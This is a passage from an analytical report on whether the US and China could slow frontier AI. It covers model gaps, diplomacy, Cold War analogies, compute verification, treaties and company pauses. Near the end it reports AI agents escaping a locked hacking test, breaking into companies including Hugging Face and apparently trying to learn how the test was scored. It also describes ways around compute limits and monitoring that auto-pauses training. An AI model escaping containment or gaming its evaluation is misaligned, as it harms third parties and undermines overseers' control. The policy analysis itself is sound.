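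Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks many people who promote the race story benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A commercial motive is a good reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false.

His argument is weaker on Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, both want to build AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. If the ambitions of private companies are enough to say that America is racing, those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba should count for China too. But these companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and nobody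 has shown that the state is directing them towards superintelligence.

Much of this evidence dates from 2025, when AI was less capable, and China's leaders may since have changed their minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But a government that sees AI as an engine of growth may become interested in superintelligence once it looks feasible. A secret programme might also be missing from policy documents, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

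There is better evidence that the United States is racing, and it goes beyond the stated aims of American companies. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, although critics said the commission offered little evidence of a Chinese programme to race against. President Trump's administration wants to remove regulations that it thinks would slow America down.

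Even so, Amodei could accept nearly everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China's aims. Amodei said that authoritarian countries would keep going, which they might do without wanting to come first. Chinese companies improve their models to win customers, and an American slowdown would not remove that motive. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence does undermine the idea that China would refuse a limit because it is set on building superintelligence. If its government mainly wants AI for manufacturing, medicine and public services, it would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, which it has never asked for.

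### How far behind are Chinese models?

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index as finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. The Index's 2025 edition calculated this kind of gap from a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking works like chess ratings, with leading models at around 1,500 points. If the 2026 figure comes from the same source, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model's answer in roughly 56 per cent of comparisons. This small difference mostly reflects how people like the answers to everyday questions, and is weaker evidence of how the models compare on hard research problems or tasks that take many hours.

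Chinese models are further behind on harder tests. Qi also quotes the bank JPMorgan as saying that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had "landed close to the US capability frontier" in the summer of 2026, while being free to download and much cheaper to run. In September these models scored 44 and 45 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of skills such as coding and scientific reasoning. The leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had reached each level of capability an average of seven months after the best American ones.

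These comparisons all leave out models that companies still use only in-house, so the true American lead could be longer. Both sides have reasons to make the gap look small. American companies can cite a small gap when they ask their government for help, and the Global Times cited one to argue that American calls for a slowdown come from anxiety about being overtaken. Most of the figures fit the view of Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

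A seven-month lead would not last long if only the United States slowed down. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Chinese would catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans would have delayed their progress by seven months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. People who worry about China therefore have a good argument against a long slowdown by America alone.

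But Chinese companies might slow down too, because some of their progress depends on American progress. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that shortly before Amodei's September essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. If slower American progress gave Chinese companies less to copy and cut their speed by a quarter, they would need 28 months to catch up in the example above, and American companies would have gained 14 months. Nobody knows the real effect, but anyone who says that China relies on copying American models cannot also assume that China would progress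 just as fast without them.

The Lawfare article adds that the race metaphor implies a finish line, which competition in AI does not have. This is right about most military and commercial uses, where being seven months behind is a disadvantage but not a decisive one. People who expect recursive self-improvement disagree. They think the finish line is the point when AI can take over its own development, because a small lead could then become unassailable within months.

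### What the two governments said in 2026

In his 12 September essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that doing it globally "will require cooperation with China". He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad.

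The next day Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, was more restrained, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

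Some Chinese commentators doubt that America would slow down, just as Amodei doubts that China would. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others. These opinions appeared in state media and may not be the leadership's. But if Chinese officials share them, they have as little reason to trust an American slowdown as Americans have to trust a Chinese one.

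The Chinese reaction does not show that Beijing would refuse all limits. Amodei proposed a slowdown that would also preserve the American lead, and a country behind in the race has an obvious reason to reject that, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Nobody in Washington has yet offered China equal limits, so its response to such an offer is unknown.

Less than two weeks later the two governments agreed to talk. Their trade negotiators had already discussed AI, in talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements,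 in which the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title means less than it seems to. He claimed that Xi seemed to like the name, but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

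The White House gave no starting date for the agreed channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to share with each other. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

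In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that work on the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. That would go further than warning each other after an accident. But in September he had said that it was important to stay ahead of China.

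Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual APEC summit of Pacific Rim leaders. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed there to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account also has Trump calling for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries were still in dispute over advanced AI chips and that their leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

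Neither government has offered to limit how fast its companies develop AI or how capable their models may become. The clearest limit they have agreed on came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new channel could still matter, because governments often talk about accidents before they discuss limits. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline. It did not restrict any weapons, but the two countries signed the partial test ban less than two months later.

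Judging by their statements, Trump opposes international limits more than Xi does. But Xi can easily support rules in general, especially since they might slow the United States, which is ahead. China regulates its AI companies closely and could probably force them to obey a limit. It is less clear whether it could check their most advanced models. China founded the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. The paper also found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

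### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons programme before. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard had helped to write, that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. Germany had excellent physicists and had started early, and some scientists who joined the American project feared that the Germans were a year or more ahead.

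Germany began work on nuclear fission, but by early 1942 its army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The army handed the research to civilians, who carried on with modest funds. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which physicists in Chicago managed in December 1942. So for most of the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing a rival that had largely dropped out.

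British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme. The Americans wanted firmer proof and found it in Strasbourg late that year, when the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers showing that the Germans were years behind. The discovery did not slow the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason to build the bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left on those grounds. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

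The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, and waiting for proof would have been a terrible risk. But by the time it was clear that Germany had no bomb, the Manhattan Project had a huge workforce, a nearly finished bomb and another enemy to use it on. If American companies build superintelligence because they fear China, learning that China was not racing might not stop them either.

The Soviet bomb project, by contrast, was real, and the United States underestimated it. Stalin approved a small project in 1942–43, which spies inside the Manhattan Project helped, and turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but it came in August 1949. In 1945 there was a good case that the Soviet Union would build nuclear weapons whatever the United States did. But the American bomb made Stalin hurry, so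 it is hard to know how fast he would have gone without one to copy and fear.

Americans believed they were racing Germany to build the atomic bomb when that race was mostly over, and they paid too little attention to the race with the Soviet Union that was under way. Since they erred in both directions, claims about whether China is racing deserve caution. Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about what Chinese leaders wanted in 2025 and still be wrong about what they will do once superintelligence looks achievable.

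### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that they were falling dangerously behind. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 of these missiles within about three years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because spy flights had found so little evidence of one, but he did not want to reveal those flights. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

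The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four ready for use. In October a senior defence official told the public that the United States was well ahead.

Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and he did not reverse this when he learned the truth. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and hundreds of other missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense for most of that time, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own forces through the 1960s and by about 1970 had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United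 States. The American build-up surely contributed to this, though the Soviet Union had other reasons, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

Americans are less likely to make such a large mistake about the capabilities of Chinese AI, because anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. China's intentions are harder to establish, because surveillance cannot reveal a decision that Xi has not yet made. But a national project to build superintelligence would be difficult to hide completely, because it would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity.

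## Could a slowdown be checked and enforced, and what would it gain?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors cannot find an algorithm that exists only in a researcher's head, and a trained model fits on a few hard drives. Most proposals therefore start with compute. Frontier AI takes huge numbers of chips, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide in bulk.

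### What an inspector could count

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. To make them, TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year at well over $100 million each. Three other companies make almost all the fast memory that goes with the chips.

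China makes its own AI chips with older machines, but the chips are fewer and less powerful. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. If they succeed, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to enforce a limit on China just by withholding equipment. Inspectors could still count chips, though, because chip factories are few and enormous wherever they are.

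Chips are harder to track after they are sold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Congress is considering a bill to require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, one of three export bills that Amodei and OpenAI support, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

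Large data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, draw about 140 megawatts with their servers and cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electrical substations.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and for how long they ran, can work out the most training it could have done. Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10^15 of these a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. In 100 days, 100,000 of them could therefore do

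100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

This gives an upper limit but doesn't show what the chips were doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later repeat a small part of the declared training to see whether they got the same result. Nobody has tried this on the scale a treaty would need.

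### Ways around a limit on compute

Better algorithms are probably the most serious problem. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, training that takes 10^27 operations today would take an eighth as much in two years and a sixty-fourth in four, so a fixed compute limit would restrict developers less and less. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, suggested that AI is now speeding this up. In a personal comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the employee said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. But a limit would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers test new ones by training models with them.

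Developers could also spread training over many sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on computers across three continents. The training took only about 6 × 10^22 operations, several thousand times fewer than Grok 4's. A large company with fast connections between its data centres could use far more computing power this way, but each data centre would still be visible.

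Models already released for public download cannot be recalled, and improving one can be cheap. DeepSeek said it spent about $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. The base model had cost roughly $6 million. A limit that covers only the initial training of large models would not cover this later training.

Some important research needs so little compute that an inspector counting chips could not detect it. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and trained their best version on eight chips in three and a half days.

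These objections show that some people would get around a limit on compute and that the limit would need regular tightening. They weaken the case for a permanent ban more than the case for a slowdown of a few years, because a permanent ban on superintelligence requires every attempt at evasion to fail, whereas a two-year delay only requires evasion to be slow and expensive.

### Caps, a treaty and the threat of sabotage

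Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while leaving companies free to build powerful tools that lack one of the three. Governments would first require companies to measure and report the compute they use, and then set hard caps on it. He suggests 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The second cap equals about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, and he includes it because even a model of modest ability could become dangerous if it ran fast enough. Built-in security features on the chips would enforce the caps, much as a stolen phone can lock itself. Developers who came close to the dangerous combination would also be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

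Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 operations was about twice the estimated size of the largest training run known in 2025. It would have stopped further growth without requiring companies to scale back, which makes it easier for them to accept but leaves little margin if the cap turns out to be too high.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken, and monitor training above 10^22. The treaty would set a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models, which would close the gap that R1 exposed. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth very roughly half a million dollars, would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could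 monitor them. People could keep using today's models.

Simple arithmetic explains why the figure is as low as 16. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but five such groups working together could do it within a year, so a determined cheat could break the limit without registering anything. Reaching 10^26 in a year would take about 500 such groups, or 8,000 chips, and whoever ran them would have to get the chips past the treaty's tracking and keep everyone involved quiet.

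Because algorithms keep improving, the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, by interviewing the researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This is what OpenAI meant by a global surveillance regime, though it would cover a few thousand specialists rather than the whole public. The team acknowledges that its treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some routes to authoritarian power. It thinks racing to superintelligence would be worse, but concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

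In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain rivals without a treaty. They argue that a state which sees a rival about to gain total dominance through AI will sabotage the project. It could start by spying, then have insiders quietly spoil the training, then attack the data centre's power or cooling with malware, and finally bomb it. If every state expects this, none will try to gain such dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states tell each other what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

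Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project could work without trust or inspectors, but it only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is obvious, while a state would have to guess when an ordinary training run had become a bid for dominance. If recursive self-improvement takes only weeks, the state might guess too late, and if it guesses too early, it may start a war over a system that posed no such threat. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers and any copies of the model intact. If Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence is near, they have little reason to threaten anyone over it. Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would only deter one state from sprinting ahead, and all of them could still advance side by side.

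### Amodei's ladder

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's September plan to seek agreement with China in stages. The two countries would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, and testing of powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. A more ambitious agreement could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify. In the meantime, he wants export controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate.

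The lower rungs make sense, since neither government gains if terrorists can make a plague. But a speed limit may not be easier to verify than a pause. Inspectors could detect many violations of a ban on large training runs by counting chips and watching power use. To verify a speed limit on self-improvement, they would need to know which model is helping which engineer with what, and that requires people inside the companies, including the Chinese ones. The better argument for Amodei's order is that a country has less to gain by cheating on a mild limit, so imperfect checks may be enough. The timing is also awkward, because he wants three to five years to build a stronger bargaining position but fears a dangerous swarm of AI agents within one year.

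His November essay concentrates on what the United States could do alone. He proposes that Congress pass a law, applying only to frontier companies, with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in detail:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they start using it in-house, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
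2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and an agency could extend the wait.
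5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

Amodei prefers these capability thresholds to caps on compute. In June, Anthropic proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. It wanted regulators to move to capability measures over time because it expected the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a regulator can't test capabilities until there is a model to test, whereas it can count chips before training starts. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be and would leave that to an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government.

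The waiting period is the most original element. To see what it would do, suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its current one, and a new model then makes the same work either two or ten times as fast.

| | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model doubles the speed | 90 days | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| New model makes work ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 | 72 | 99 |

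If AI doubles the speed of development, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 30 days, because work continues at the old speed during the wait. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the same wait delays the next model by 54 days and makes development take four times as long. The rule therefore has little effect while self-improvement is mild and much more when it becomes explosive. A 60-day wait would limit any company to about six generations of models a year, a 90-day wait to about four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself to about 26.

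*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR recently found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the example is roughly right, the wait would be a small burden on companies at present, which is a good argument for introducing it now. The phrase "much more capable" is the proposal's weak point, because a company could produce a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never trigger the wait unless regulators measured the total improvement.

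Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports most of the plan but doubts that it can be enforced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a company could not game. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass some kind of AI law, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects an unfavorable response from the White House.

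### OpenAI's limit and how it would measure it

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that something far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

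They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The logarithm of perplexity, which he uses, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. An OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

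With a common number, developers could tell that they were entering unknown territory before anyone had invented a test for it. Pachocki also acknowledges its weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains from outside the initial training, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and tiny improvements near it could mean big leaps in intelligence.

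The third weakness may rule out perplexity as the main limit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems and carry out long tasks, mostly through later training. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made much of this progress without breaking the agreement.

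Outsiders would also struggle to check the scores, because OpenAI calculates them on its own private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' point that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They would leave the limits to an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. Congress could combine the two by making perplexity one of several measures in a law that regulators enforce.

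### What evaluators inside a company can see

Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds both depend on facts that normally only a company's staff know. Embedded evaluators are meant to learn those facts. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as its internal risk assessors.

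With that access, an evaluator could read training records, see which models engineers use and check whether a company waited 60 days. They could also look for problems in the training that are hard to find from outside with only the finished model. They could confirm that a company was complying without revealing its capabilities to rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about each other's capabilities can make racers more reckless.

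But evaluators can only show that a company follows its safety practices, not that those practices are good enough. They may miss a project that managers hide from most employees, and they cannot inspect companies that have not given them access.

Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Mowshowitz writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of what employees can see, to protect their intellectual property. If American companies that volunteered for this hold back secrets from an American nonprofit, Chinese companies will hardly show more to foreign inspectors. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to rely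 at first on checking chips, power and data centres.

### What the time would buy

A slowdown would be pointless if nobody used the time well, even if inspectors could verify it. Amodei thought the 2023 models were too weak to justify a pause, but today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He would use the time to train models more carefully, study how they work internally and test them for longer.

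He is probably right that a year of alignment research is worth more now than it was in 2023. But governments could also have used a pause to begin tracking chips, train inspectors and negotiate with China while the models were still too weak to do much harm. They now have to do all of this in a hurry. His argument also gives no basis for deciding when to slow down, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point the danger of waiting outweighs the extra knowledge, and Amodei thinks that point has come.

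A pause could also end in a sudden jump. Suppose developers normally multiply their training compute by four each year and keep buying chips during a two-year pause. When it ends, they can train a model with 16 times the compute of the last one. If algorithms have also become eight times as efficient, effective compute rises 128-fold in one step. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models whose failures might have warned them.

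This is a good reason to prefer pacing to a pause that ends with no limits, but a weaker reason to oppose any pause. Companies are unlikely to keep buying as many chips if they aren't allowed to use them for training, and governments could limit chip production or raise the cap in stages. Even with the jump, AI would reach that level of capability two years later than it would have without a pause, after two more years of safety research.

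The greatest harm from delay would be the loss of the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the most extreme case, suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75 per cent of humanity, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold is 0.075 points.

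Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, like the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, should accept a year's delay that cuts it to 9 per cent, even in the extreme case. Someone who puts the risk at half a per cent should refuse, because even eliminating it would not make up for the deaths during the delay. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out the chance that a dictatorship would use the time to take the lead, which would weaken the case.

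The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon and could escape control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be similar. They would rather make society resilient and reduce the uncertainty about where AI is heading. If they are right, strict limits would concentrate AI in a few approved organisations without preventing a catastrophe. But they also expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods. Delaying the next frontier model by a year or two would then hold back few of the benefits, since most organisations would still be learning to use existing models.

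## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down?

If no company can slow down alone, a company that tries should soon fall behind its rivals. Before 2026, few cases could test this. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each interrupted some of their work more than once, without announcing any agreement to do so together.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk.

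No frontier company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so his company may have met part of the request without intending to. Google did not meet it, since it said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December and claimed was better than GPT-4 on most tests.

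Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the same month, before the letter appeared. When he presented it in July, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it. Given when he registered xAI, the failure of the pause cannot have been his only reason for starting the company.

The letter's failure is weak evidence that companies cannot pause, because hardly anyone running a frontier company wanted to.

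### Anthropic drops its pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond each level until it had matching safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

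Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the replaceability argument, which had earlier been given as a reason to start building. Using it as a reason not to stop is consistent, but it removes the promise to stop in the situation where that promise mattered most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a rival close behind is tempted to cut its precautions, and the new policy no longer requires a leader in that position to stop.

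### What the companies did between June and November

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It did not pause on its own, and five days later it released a new model, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. In stag hunt terms, Anthropic had offered to cooperate, but nobody had yet shown that its competitors would too.

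Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. Altman told reporters that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

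"Pacing the Frontier", an employ petition from the same summer, urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wanted governments to be able to slow everyone down, and did not ask their own employers to go first. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes the petition less of a staff revolt than it might appear.

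OpenAI meanwhile did some of what the petition said no company could afford. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. If the staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

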